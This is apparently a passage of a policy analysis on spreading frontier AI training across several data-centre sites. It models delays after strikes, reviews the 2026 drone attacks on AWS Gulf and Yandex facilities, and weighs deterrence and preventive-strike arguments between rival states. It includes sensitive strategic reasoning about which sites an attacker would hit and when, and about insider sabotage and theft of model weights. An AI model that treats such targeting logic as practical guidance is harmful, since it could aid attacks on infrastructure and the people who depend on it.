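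Fibre to a more distant site is cheap. At Epoch AI's price of about $60,000 per kilometre, an extra 300 km adds $18 million. Finding another power plant with several hundred megawatts to spare is harder. If there isn't one, the state has to build new generating capacity or accept less computing power in exchange for the distance.

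## What dispersal protects against and what it does not

Whether or not a rival would ever attack, the value of dispersal after an attack depends on how many chips still work. Suppose a run uses N equal sites and an attack permanently destroys k of them. The survivors hold a share 1 − k/N of the computing power, so the remaining work takes N/(N − k) times as long. If the original plan had r days left, the attack adds

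delay = r × k/(N − k)

For example, if a 100-day run on eight sites loses two of them on day 50, the other six need 50 × 8/6 = 67 days for the second half, so the run finishes on about day 117. The same attack would add 30 days if it came on day 10 and about three if it came on day 90. These figures leave out the time that fault-tolerant software needs to drop the lost sites and the slowdown from dispersal. If splitting the run made it take 7% longer, it would finish on day 107 without an attack and on day 126 with an attack on day 50.

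A state that loses its only campus on day 50 has to rebuild or find other chips. If it had a saved copy of the model elsewhere and rebuilt in six months, it would finish around day 280. It might finish sooner by taking chips from other work, since Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs use under a quarter of research compute. With a reserve cluster half as powerful as the lost campus, the run would finish on day 150. So the gain from dispersal depends partly on what other chips the state owns and whether they are far enough away to survive the same attack.

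### Corrections to the simple model

The table shows when a 100-day run would finish if it lost sites on day 50.

| Equal sites | One lost | Two lost | Four lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Day 150 | Run stops | Run stops |
| 4 | Day 117 | Day 150 | Run stops |
| 8 | Day 107 | Day 117 | Day 150 |
| 16 | Day 103 | Day 107 | Day 117 |
| 23 | Day 102 | Day 105 | Day 111 |

Each additional site helps less. If the attacker can destroy only one site, going from two sites to four saves 33 days, but going from eight to sixteen saves about four days. Every site also adds to the cost of guards, staff and permits. If the attacker can destroy half the sites, however many there are, adding more saves no time.

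Sites rarely have equal computing power, so the planner should replace k/N with the share of the run's computing power that the attack removes. Suppose one of eight sites holds 30% of the chips and the other seven hold 10% each. Losing the largest and one other leaves 60%, and the run finishes on day 133 instead of the day 117 expected with equal sites. An attacker who knows the sizes would hit the largest site first, so equal sites give the best protection against the worst case.

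Dispersal also makes it more likely that some chips will be lost. If every site independently had a 25% chance of being destroyed, a single campus would have a 25% chance of losing everything. With eight sites, the chance of losing them all would be about 0.0015%, but the chance of losing at least one would be 90%. On average, three-quarters of the chips would survive in both cases. Dispersal replaces a moderate chance of complete failure with a high chance of delay, which is worthwhile for a state that can tolerate the delay.

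This calculation is too kind to dispersal, because one event can disable several sites. Let c be the chance of an event that disables every site at once, and p the chance that each site fails independently otherwise. The chance of losing everything is then

c + (1 − c) × pᴺ

If there is a 2% chance that a shared failure disables every site, and each site also has an independent 25% chance of being lost, the chance of total loss is 26.5% with one site, 2.4% with four and 2.0% with eight. Adding sites cannot bring it below 2%. To reduce it further, the state would have to remove what the sites share, such as a control system or a power source.

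Dependencies that only some sites share also matter. If eight sites form four pairs, and each pair relies on its own electrical substation, destroying two substations stops four sites. The run then finishes on day 150, as it would if the state had four sites and lost two. A planner should therefore count the groups of sites that can fail independently of each other rather than the individual sites.

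### The Gulf strikes of 2026

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing division, groups its data centres into availability zones. Each zone has its own power, cooling and network equipment, so that a fire or power cut in one leaves the others working. Each region has at least three zones.

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones struck two AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and another drone exploded near a third data centre, in Bahrain, and damaged it. The strikes knocked out two of the three zones in the UAE and one in Bahrain, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. The article cites the Uptime Institute, a data-centre advisory body, as calling this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of that size. Amazon, quoted in Markovic (2026), *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, said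 the strikes caused structural damage and cut power, and that in some cases water from fire suppression caused further damage.

The expected recovery time kept growing. Early in March, Fox Business' *Amazon data centers damaged by drone strikes in the Middle East* reported that full recovery could take at least a day. By 30 April Amazon expected recovery in the UAE to take several months and still listed 37 services there as disrupted, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). A second zone in Bahrain had also failed in April, which took the whole Bahrain region offline. On 15 September Amazon announced that it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones. In late October, more than seven months after the first strikes, EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on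 AI infrastructure* (2026) reported that Amazon still hadn't restored service in Bahrain or parts of the UAE. Amazon plans its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

The availability zones (AZs) in an AWS region all lie within 100 km of each other, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026). That is a sensible distance for surviving accidents. If three zones each had an independent 1% chance of being down, two or more would be down at once about 0.03% of the time. But an attacker can choose to hit two zones on the same day. In a notice quoted in Reuters' *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*, Amazon said the damage in Bahrain "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand".

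Bahrain also did worse than the surviving-compute formula would suggest. It lost two of its three or more zones, which should have left some capacity, but the whole region became unavailable. In the UAE, the third zone kept running in March, although Business Standard's *Amazon Web Services' data centres in UAE, Bahrain damaged by drone strikes* reported indirect effects on some of its services. A copy of Amazon's September notice on StatusGator's *Monitoring Dashboard* lists all three UAE zones as affected. Shared services probably explain part of this, since many AWS products rely on the same storage and database systems. A training site could stop for a similar reason if it needed a login system or data store at a destroyed site.

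Customers who used more distant regions did much better. Amazon's *AWS Bahrain Region disrupted by ongoing conflict* says many customers were already operating from other parts of the world. Most of them had left Bahrain before the second zone failed, because Amazon had advised them to move after the first failure. But the UAE and Bahrain are separate AWS regions, with capitals more than 400 km apart, and a single campaign hit both. One explosion or power failure is unlikely to stop two sites a few hundred kilometres apart, but an attacker with long-range drones can still reach both.

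The UAE may be about to disperse its AI computing in response. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* cites six unnamed people on changes to a planned 5-gigawatt campus. Four of them expect the campus to become a network of sites across the country. Officials are also considering air defences and underground buildings. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, says work is going to plan, and EnterpriseAM described the revision as unfinished in late October. A network would force an attacker to hit more targets, but all of them would still be in one fairly small country.

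### Repeated strikes on Yandex

Ukraine's strikes on the Russian technology company Yandex in October 2026 came closer to an attack on AI training. In four days, drones hit data centres in Sasovo, Kaluga and Vladimir, towns about 200 to 400 km apart. Two shut down completely and the third was damaged, according to *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia* (Antoniuk, 2026). Reports differ on whether the company has five or six data centres.

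Dispersal helped at first, because Yandex could move work to its other sites after losing Sasovo. It reported that those sites were running normally, with some limits on creating new cloud resources (Antoniuk, 2026, *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike*). After the second strike, an analyst quoted in *Ukraine hits second major tech site, expanding range of targets inside Russia* (2026) warned that Yandex would no longer be able to shift work this way if the attacks continued. The third strike came within days, and Yandex then called its remaining infrastructure unstable. Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026) reported that the company had not restored its services by 12 October.

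Yandex's AI computing was less dispersed than its number of data centres suggested. Two of the three supercomputers it uses to train AI models were in Sasovo, and the third was apparently in Vladimir, according to Infobae's *Ucrania golpeó tres centros de datos de Yandex y desató apagones digitales* (2026). By hitting about half the data centres, Ukraine shut every site that held one of these machines, though the machines may be repairable. Infobae also cites a Russian newspaper's source who said replacing damaged equipment could take up to six months.

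Both campaigns show why a saved copy has to be somewhere the attack can't reach. Amazon's customers permanently lost data they had kept only in the damaged zones. The founder of a small Russian dating app had a backup but couldn't reach it because it was also in Yandex's cloud. A saved copy of a trillion-weight model takes up only about 12 terabytes, so even a state that trains on a single campus can send copies to several distant places.

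### Why a cloud outage is imperfect evidence

A well-prepared training run should survive an attack better than AWS's Gulf regions did. It can stop for an hour and finish an hour late, whereas cloud services have to respond at once, so an hour's outage is a failure. A training run can also continue more slowly with half its chips, but cloud providers need enough capacity free to take over customers' work. Mike Chapple, a professor of information technology quoted by AP, warned that losing several data centres could leave too little spare capacity for this.

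The recovery times are harder to apply. A state in a race would have more reason to hurry than Amazon, which could serve its Gulf customers from other continents while fighting continued around the damaged buildings. But rebuilding could also take the state longer, because the newest AI chips are scarcer than ordinary servers and a rival that had destroyed a campus once might strike again. So seven months is a poor forecast for any particular campus, though it makes a rebuild within a few weeks look optimistic.

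The cases are good evidence that one campaign can disable several data centres and that repairs take a long time. They don't show whether a training run split across eight sites would continue on six after losing two, because neither Amazon's notices nor the reports on Yandex describe a run split across the damaged sites.

### Attacks that reach every site

Distance helps against drones and missiles because they damage particular places, but faulty software can cause trouble everywhere at once. AP noted that the Gulf strikes caused local disruption, whereas earlier software failures at AWS had caused widespread outages around the world.

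| Attack | What one success can affect | Effect of adding sites |
|---|---|---|
| Physical strike | One site, or several close together | Strong protection if the others can work alone |
| Cyberattack on power or cooling | One site, or all sites with the same controls | Protection only where the controls are separate |
| Corrupted data or code | Every copy of the model | Almost no protection |
| Insider | Whatever that person has access to | Less damage from local staff, but more staff to trust |
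| Theft of weights | The complete model | Greater risk, because there are more copies |

A cyberattack on cooling may leave the chips intact, so operators could restart a site within days. If two of eight sites stopped for ten days, the run would lose the equivalent of 2.5 days of training. If all eight used the same control software and the attack stopped them together, the run would lose all ten days, as it would on a single campus. Separate control systems and passwords therefore protect against this kind of attack better than distance does.

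Corrupted training data can do more damage than a missile. An error in one site's contribution reaches every copy of the model at the next exchange, whereas a physical strike leaves good copies at the surviving sites. If corruption starts on day 20 and engineers discover it on day 60, they have to return to the day-20 copy and repeat 40 days of work, whether they have one site or eight. That is more than twice the 17 days lost when a strike removes two of eight sites on day 50.

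Keeping only the latest saved copy isn't enough. Saving a trillion-weight model every day for 100 days would take 1.2 petabytes of storage, which is a small expense for a frontier developer. But old copies only limit the loss if someone notices a problem.

Having several sites could make some faults easier to notice. One site could repeat a sample of another's calculations, or the software could compare updates from different sites, much as Di-PS reduces the influence of updates that look abnormal. Neither check would catch a mistake in data or code that all the sites share. To guard against shared mistakes, the state could install new software at one site and wait before installing it at the others. It could also use different equipment at different sites, which seems feasible because Google's decoupled learners worked with two generations of chips. Both measures take extra engineering time,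 and the first delays useful fixes as well as harmful changes.

The harm an insider can do depends on what that person can reach. A technician who can enter one building can damage that site, while an engineer who can change the shared training code can damage the whole run. Spreading the run over more sites limits the harm each technician can do, but it also requires more technicians. If seven extra sites needed 200 people each, and one person in 10,000 were willing to commit sabotage, there would be a 13% chance of at least one saboteur among the new staff. The state gains from dispersal only if it keeps local staff away from the shared code and very few people can change that code on their own.

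Dispersal makes theft of the weights more likely, and a theft could erase a racing state's entire lead without slowing the run. At the 2% annual risk per site assumed earlier, a state with eight sites would face about a 15% risk of at least one theft each year.

The state could compromise by splitting each copy of the model between two sites, which would have to be close together to handle the extra traffic between them. Eight sites would then hold four copies, and a thief would have to break into both sites in a pair to steal one. The annual chance of a complete copy being stolen would fall from 15% to about 0.16% if break-ins were independent, but they wouldn't be, so it would fall much less. A strike on either site would also stop its partner until engineers rearranged the model. Without that repair, losing one site on day 50 would delay the finish to day 117 instead of day 107.

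## How a rival may respond to dispersal

The surviving-compute formula takes the number of destroyed sites as given, but a rival chooses whether to attack, when, and with what. In the earlier example, a strike on day 50 delayed training by about six months for a state with one campus, but by only 17 days for a state that lost two of its eight sites. To cause a six-month delay, the rival would have to destroy seven of the eight, since destroying six adds only 150 days. If each strike independently has a 70% chance of destroying its target, the rival has a 70% chance of destroying the single campus, but only a 26% chance of destroying at least seven of the eight sites.

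A rival facing those odds might give up on striking, strike before most of the sites open, use broader or harsher means, or disperse its own training.

### Giving up on a strike

Dispersal works best if the rival decides that a strike would achieve too little. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, call this deterrence by denial, which means discouraging an attack by making it unlikely to succeed. They doubt that sabotage would reliably stop an AI project, because a state could rebuild destroyed data centres, move the training run elsewhere, or spread it over several sites from the start. A rival that fired missiles at a nuclear power would be taking an enormous risk to delay the run by 17 days.

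David Abecassis makes a similar point about hacking in *Refining MAIM*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. If sites have different hardware and operators, one cyberattack is unlikely to reach them all before someone notices and turns off the power. He adds that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have hit. Disabling 11% of a 100-day run's chips on day 50 would delay it by about six days. Centrifuges are a loose comparison, though, especially for sites that share control software.

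Abecassis also mentions tabletop exercises in which American and Chinese teams sabotaged each other's AI projects. The sabotage slowed both sides, but he never saw it halt either side. He admits the sample is small, and a game's outcome depends heavily on how effective its designers assume sabotage is.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the threat of sabotage is useful even if it can't stop a determined state, because that state would have to spend heavily on protection and would have less left for research. This is a good argument about burying data centres but a weaker one about dispersing them, because on good fibre dispersal slows training by only a few per cent, and companies may build some of the sites anyway.

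Dispersal makes a state safer from missile strikes but not from theft, so a rival that gives up on strikes can still steal the model. One defender of MAIM, commenting under Wildeford and Delaney's article, says theft is arguably a form of sabotage because it narrows the gap between the two states.

### Striking before the sites are ready

A state is unlikely to be able to open eight data centres at once. While only two are working, a rival able to destroy two sites could stop the whole training run. Once all eight are working, the same attack would remove only a quarter of the chips. A rival that expects the other six sites to open therefore has a reason to attack before they do.

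A simple model shows how strong that reason can be. Let *q* be the rival's estimate of the chance that the project will become a mortal threat. A strike would stop the project with probability *s* now and *s′* later. Stopping a real threat spares the rival a harm *V*, and attacking costs it *C*, including retaliation. Then

value of striking now = q × s × V − C

value of waiting = q × (s′ × V − C)

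A rival that waits goes to war only if the threat turns out to be real. The table uses invented values: *C* is 1, *V* is 10, *q* is 30% and *s* is 80%. If the project stays on one campus, a later strike is as likely to work as an early one. If the state disperses the project, a later strike's chance of working falls to 20%.

| Rival's choice | Project stays on one campus | State is dispersing the project |
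|---|---|---|
| Strike now | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Wait until the threat is clear | 2.1 | 0.3 |

So the rival waits in the first case and attacks in the second. More generally, as long as a later strike would still be worth its cost, the rival gains by striking now if

q > C / (C + (s − s′) × V)

This threshold is 100% for a campus that stays equally vulnerable, so the rival has no reason to attack until it is certain. It is 14% for the dispersing state. The 14% figure depends on the invented inputs, but any expected fall in the rival's chance of success lowers the threshold.

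In the model, a rival who waits learns the truth in time. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, thinks a real rival might not, because an AI breakthrough could come faster than spies can detect it. He describes a spiral in which each side fears the other will attack and so tries to attack first. This could happen even if both states trained on single campuses, and dispersal would add to the pressure to attack first.

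Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models. But they blame this incentive on the race to superintelligence and argue that it exists whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. They also expect superintelligence to take months to years once AI systems fully automate AI research, while Abecassis takes seriously the possibility that it would take days or weeks. If it takes months, a rival has time to attack existing sites, but the state building it doesn't have time to build new ones, so it would have to disperse beforehand.

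Dispersing early also makes an early strike less likely, because *q* is low while the sites are running ordinary commercial work. Wildeford and Delaney point out that most people now see AI training as normal and missile attacks on data centres as outrageous. A rival would find it very hard to justify bombing a half-built site with no alarming project inside. So the pressure to strike early is greatest when a state starts dispersing late, after its rival has become afraid.

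### Broader or harsher attacks

If limited strikes can't remove enough computing power, the rival may attack something else. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* lists steps China might take against an American superintelligence project, ranging from cyberattacks and cutting fibre cables, through assassinating leading researchers and firing missiles at data centres and the power grid, to using nuclear weapons. A nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere produces an electromagnetic pulse that damages electronics over a huge area, and Delaney thinks a few such explosions could set American AI back by years. Placing sites 1,000 km apart does little against a pulse that reaches across a continent. It also doesn't protect researchers who all work in one city, or the supply of new chips, which Hendrycks and Khoja think a powerful state could block for months or years.

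More targets also make a conventional missile attack easier to mistake for a nuclear one. According to Delaney, China's long-range missiles don't seem able to carry out a strike that the United States would recognize as non-nuclear. One missile heading for a remote campus would already be alarming, but eight heading for different parts of the country would look more like the start of a nuclear war. The risk of such a mistake might deter China from attacking, but it would make the consequences worse if deterrence failed.

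Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, think there are already too many targets for the threat of attack to be credible. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr repeats an argument he made earlier with Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. This is more convincing for a whole AI industry than for one training run, which would use far fewer sites (23 in Epoch AI's large design). The argument also depends on distance. Ukraine used drones to hit about half of Yandex's data centres in four days, but a rival across the Pacific would find that much harder.

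In the MIRI essay, Abecassis worries about what a rival would do if limited sabotage failed. A state that believes superintelligence will give it permanent security won't stop just to avoid a delay, so the rival would have to deter it by threatening punishment, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI or a general war. He considers this much more dangerous than threatening only to stop the project.

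*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became highly resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, deterrence would rest on ballistic attacks alone, "a dangerously unstable situation". Dispersal is somewhat different because it mainly blunts limited physical strikes and does little against corrupted code or shared passwords. A rival that can still slow the project by hacking has less reason to turn to missiles. But if a state disperses its sites and also closes every route for hackers, its rival may have only the worst attacks left as effective options.

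Dispersal makes a state safer from a rival that wants to avoid a wider war. But if the rival would rather fight such a war than lose the AI race, dispersal may spread the harm to more of the country.

### A rival that disperses too

The rival could also disperse its own training. Suppose the leading state needs 100 days for a run and its rival needs 130. If only the leader disperses and its run takes 7% longer, its lead shrinks from 30 days to 23. If both disperse and slow by the same percentage, their runs take 107 and 139 days and the lead is about 32 days, but the leader loses most of its ability to stop the rival's run by force.

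Mazarr thinks both sides would be safer. He recommends hiding, dispersing, defending and hardening AI infrastructure so that nobody could hope to disable it in a first strike. He compares this to the Cold War, when neither superpower could gain by attacking first because the other would keep enough weapons to retaliate. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also draw on the nuclear rivalry and propose making the AI industry more resilient to deter conflict. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most mental work.)

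The comparison is imperfect because a missile that survives an attack lets a state punish the attacker, whereas a training run that survives lets the state finish the project that provoked the attack. Mazarr would answer that finishing won't bring dominance. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, at different times in different fields, so that no single moment gives one side an absolute advantage. If he is right, neither side has much reason to strike, and dispersal on both sides is reassuring. Hendrycks and Khoja, however, think automated AI research could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one. If so, and both projects were well protected, neither state could stop the other when it most wanted to.

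### The case for staying vulnerable

Hendrycks and colleagues want AI projects to remain open to attack. They consider burying data centres both costly and unwise. They compare limiting such protection to the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. They also recommend remote sites, so that an attack would kill few civilians and be less likely to start a larger war.

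The recommendation to build data centres far from cities doesn't limit how far apart they can be. A state could follow it by putting eight sites in eight deserts, which would make its training run much harder to stop. In practice, dispersing sites to get electricity may conflict with the recommendation. An attack on a site beside a gas plant, as in Epoch AI's design, could damage power supplies that civilians depend on, and Delaney advises supporters of MAIM to build well away from such infrastructure.

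In their reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja advise states to avoid hardening that rivals could see as a drastic escalation, though they discuss hardening in general and don't single out dispersal. They say that if a state hardens its project, refuses to negotiate and ignores milder sabotage, others will have ample proof of its hostile intentions and could justifiably consider further action. The defender of MAIM who commented on Wildeford and Delaney's article can imagine states coming to regard the dispersal of computing power as an act of war. The commenter also suggests that states might agree to keep their computing centralised even after technology allowed them to spread it out.

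Companies also disperse training for commercial reasons, which makes this test of intentions less reliable. Microsoft has linked its Wisconsin and Atlanta sites partly for electrical power, so a rival can't infer from the link alone that the United States is preparing to ride out an attack. A link to an expensive site with no commercial advantage would be stronger evidence of such preparation.

Rehman and colleagues, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, raise a different objection. They argue that a state would lose about as much by halting its AI programme as by having a rival destroy it, so the threat of attack gives it little reason to halt. Dispersal strengthens this objection, because the state would then lose less from an attack than from halting. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that escalating sabotage would still show the racing state how far its rivals were willing to go. They don't believe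 that a state expecting such a response would pursue dominance regardless of the consequences.

Delaney combines these uncertainties into a rough forecast. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect a sole American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is about 25%. He lists distributed training among the reasons the United States might not back down. If it lowered the last figure to 40%, that chance would fall to about 17%.

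He also says that those who prefer MAIM to an American race should build remote data centres and stop short of the highest level of cyber security, so that rivals can see inside and sabotage them without missiles. Those who prefer the race, he thinks, should harden data centres and invest in distributed training. If the threat of strikes restrains both sides, a state that protects its own project weakens the restraint on itself, whereas protection is a gain if strikes are simply a danger to a project the state has every right to pursue.

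A state that disperses its AI training while still racing for dominance makes a strike harder but leaves its rival with the same motive for one. Such a state therefore can't rely on RAND's argument that resilience brings stability. Mazarr pairs dispersal with formal promises not to attack the other side's AI and with restraint in using AI to dominate. Frelinger and Mueller say their strategy isn't meant to win the race.

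### False alarms and declared sites

A rival may also attack because it misunderstands what it sees. Arnold gives the example of American officials who notice China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is only preparing a national cloud service. He expects AI development to be spread over many laboratories, some with several worksites, which would strain intelligence agencies' resources. Splitting a single training run across sites adds to that strain.

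Dispersing sites doesn't necessarily hide them. Even the smallest site in Epoch AI's design would be hard to conceal from satellites. It is much harder to tell from outside whether eight data centres are training one model together or serving thousands of customers than it is to spot them.

Dispersal can make warnings less reliable and also make a rival more willing to act on them. Suppose analysts examine 200 groups of linked data centres, of which 10 are working on something their government would consider a mortal threat. They flag nine of the 10, but also 10% of the 190 harmless groups, or 19, so only 32% of their warnings are correct. With the values in the earlier table, that would still be enough to justify attacking a state in the middle of dispersing, since the threshold was 14%. If the project were staying on one campus, the rival would wait for better evidence.

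A state could reduce the first problem by publishing the locations of its sites and letting inspectors check how they were used. If inspections cut the share of harmless groups that analysts flagged from 10% to 1%, there would be about two false alarms instead of 19, and 82% of warnings would be correct. The state would keep most of the protection of dispersal, which comes from the number of sites and the distance between them, but it would lose any benefit from secrecy. Inspectors might also learn enough to help their own country catch up, since, as Arnold points out, there is little difference between monitoring a rival and stealing its secrets.

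*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that deterrence by sabotage needs security strong enough to keep AI from terrorists and other non-state groups, but weak enough for rival governments to see each other's progress and sabotage it. Declaring dispersed sites would let rivals see the project but not easily stop it. That should reduce attacks by mistake, but it wouldn't satisfy Hendrycks and colleagues, who want rivals to be able to stop the project as well as see it.

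Inspectors also don't yet have all the tools they would need. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that AI-assisted verification will help in the far future, when AI development needs less centralised computing. Arnold replies that these tools may not arrive until AI has already passed the critical thresholds. Hendrycks and Khoja call the early work promising and argue that states will build such tools only if something as serious as the threat of sabotage forces them to. Abecassis finds this circular, since a state can't threaten to punish violations it can't detect. Much remains to be done. Proposals from the think tank IFP include building a fully verifiable data centre and having intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing without the other side's cooperation.

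Independent monitoring would matter even if inspections worked, because a state could declare eight sites and secretly build a ninth. Accurate information also won't calm a rival if the threat is real. If inspectors confirmed that eight linked sites were training a system meant to secure lasting dominance, the rival's alarm would be justified, and it would know exactly which locations to attack.

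## When a racing state should accept the penalty

Dispersal is certain to make training less efficient, while training on a single campus risks a long stoppage. A state can compare the two by expressing both in days. It can then ask two questions, which may have different answers: whether dispersal shortens the expected delay, and whether it improves the chance of finishing before the rival.

### Turning wasted compute into days

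Suppose the compute used in the largest training runs grows by a factor g each year, and dispersal wastes a share p of a state's compute. The state then has only as much useful compute as an undispersed project had slightly earlier. The gap in years is

delay = ln(1/(1 − p)) / ln(g)

where ln is the natural logarithm. If g is 5, wasting 5% of compute costs about 12 days, wasting 10% costs 24, and wasting 20% costs 51. At that rate, frontier compute grows by about 11% in 24 days, which makes up for a 10% loss.

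A state can also keep the same chips and run the job for longer. A 100-day run that wastes 10% of its compute then takes 111 days, so the delay is 11 days instead of the 24 given by the growth formula. Extending the run is quicker because each extra day adds 1% to the compute of a 100-day run, while frontier growth adds only 0.44% a day. It remains quicker for any run shorter than about 227 days, but it occupies chips that the state needs for its next model. The planner should therefore count the added days if one run will decide the race, and use the growth formula if the state expects to train a long series of models.

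The table converts the penalties measured earlier in both ways.

| Penalty | Share of compute wasted | Days added to a 100-day run | Delay if g = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous training, 4% slower | 3.8% | 4 | 9 days |
| Synchronous training, 7% slower | 6.5% | 7 | 15 days |
| Eight DiLoCo learners, 24% more compute | 19.4% | 24 | 49 days |

The growth factor, g = 5, is an assumption. If g were 3, wasting 10% of compute would cause a delay of 35 days. The true delay may well be shorter than 24 days, because algorithms improve along with hardware. IFP estimates that 16 times as much compute should give a lead of about 13 months, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* That corresponds to a g of about 13 in the formula, which reduces the delay to 15 days.

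Moving chips from other work would also reduce the delay. Making up a 7% slowdown would take the 0.7% to 1.6% of research compute calculated earlier, which the formula converts to a delay of two to four days. The delay could be even smaller if pretraining's share of compute keeps shrinking. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites a SemiAnalysis projection that pretraining will fall to 7% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute by late 2026, from 67% in early 2024. Wasting 20% of that 7% would cause a delay of about three days. These reductions are possible only if the state has suitable chips at the right sites and the run can use them without exceeding its critical batch size.

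A planner can also use benchmark scores to convert a loss of quality into a delay, but not precisely. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. A model that scored one point lower because of dispersal would be about 26 days behind. But the uncertainty range for one version of GPT-5.2 spans more than eight points, or about seven months of progress, so a planner would learn more from measuring loss in controlled training runs.

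### Whether a delay compounds

AI systems now help to build their successors, but a single delay still doesn't grow by itself. Suppose a state needs 200 days to build one model and, with that model's help, 100 days to build the next. If a hold-up postpones the first model by 10 days, the next one arrives on day 310 instead of day 300, still 10 days late. A penalty that recurs at each stage does add up. If dispersal makes both stages take 10% longer, the next model arrives on day 330, or 30 days late.

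Each day of delay means losing more progress when research speeds up. The best outside evidence of such a speed-up is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's models had improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it.

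The size of the effect is much less certain than that interval suggests. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders can't easily check METR's judgement.

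If progress did run 1.9 times as fast, a 24-day delay would lose as much progress as a 46-day delay did before. Wasting 10% of compute would weaken a model by the same amount as before, but the faster project would make up the difference in about 13 days instead of 24. This favours dispersal for a state that can accept a slightly weaker model on schedule, because the setback it wants to avoid is a long rebuild. This may not hold very near the end of a race. *Against racing to AGI* warns that an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of AI rapidly enables the next, could quickly open a large gap between competitors.

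### Comparing expected delays

If each day of delay is equally harmful, the state should disperse when

d < q₁D₁ − qₙDₙ

Here d is the delay that dispersal causes without any attack. For a single campus, q₁ is the chance of a disabling strike and D₁ is the setback it causes. qₙ and Dₙ are the same quantities for n sites.

In the earlier example, losing the only campus meant 180 days of rebuilding, while losing two of eight sites caused a setback of roughly 20 days. If a strike has the same probability q in both cases, dispersal that slows training by seven days is worthwhile when 7 < q × (180 − 20), which means q must exceed about 4%. The next table varies the penalty and the time needed to recover from losing the campus, with the dispersed setback fixed at 20 days.

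| Delay from dispersal | Campus loss costs 50 days | 180 days | 365 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 23% | 4% | 2% |
| 24 days | 80% | 15% | 7% |
| 51 days | Never worthwhile | 32% | 15% |

Recovery time matters as much as the training penalty and is much harder to predict, as the repairs after the Gulf strikes showed. A planner should spend some effort estimating it before paying for a better measurement of a 4% slowdown.

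Dispersal can also change how likely the rival is to strike. If it cuts the chance of a strike from 10% to 2%, the expected saving is 18 − 0.4 = 17.6 days, enough to justify a seven-day penalty but not a 24-day one. If it alarms the rival and raises the chance from 5% to 15%, the expected saving is 9 − 3 = 6 days, too little to justify even the seven-day penalty.

Averages can mislead a racing state, though. A 5% chance of a 180-day setback is an average loss of nine days. A state four months ahead would still lead after a certain loss of nine days, but would probably lose the race after a 180-day setback. It therefore needs to know how often its lead would survive.

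### How large the lead is

Most systematic comparisons put China's best models several months behind America's. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months between 2023 and December 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, estimated in spring 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind.

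DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of only about two months. CAISI's figure seems more reliable, because CAISI chose its tests in advance and included some that aren't public, which are harder for developers to train for. CAISI belongs to one of the two governments in the race, but Epoch AI's similar estimate makes national bias a less likely explanation for the difference.

Other reports describe a much closer race. La Nouvelle Tribune's *États-Unis ou Chine* (2026) relays a claim from the South China Morning Post that the gap had shrunk to a few weeks in July 2026. The Next Web (2026) cites Stanford's AI Index, which put the best American model only 2.7% ahead in March 2026 on Arena, a leaderboard based on users' preferences. The difference was 39 rating points, which on the usual scale means that users would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. This can't be converted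 into a lead in time, and models that are this close on ordinary questions can still differ greatly on difficult research.

The gap may have widened again since the summer. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in November that a lag of three to six months could grow to nine, as the United States tightened rules on renting chips to Chinese firms and American companies improved their defences against distillation (training one model on another's output). The lead may also be larger than public releases suggest, because American laboratories often keep their best models to themselves for a while. ChinaTalk's article adds two months to Epoch AI's estimate of seven for this reason, though it presents this as a personal estimate.

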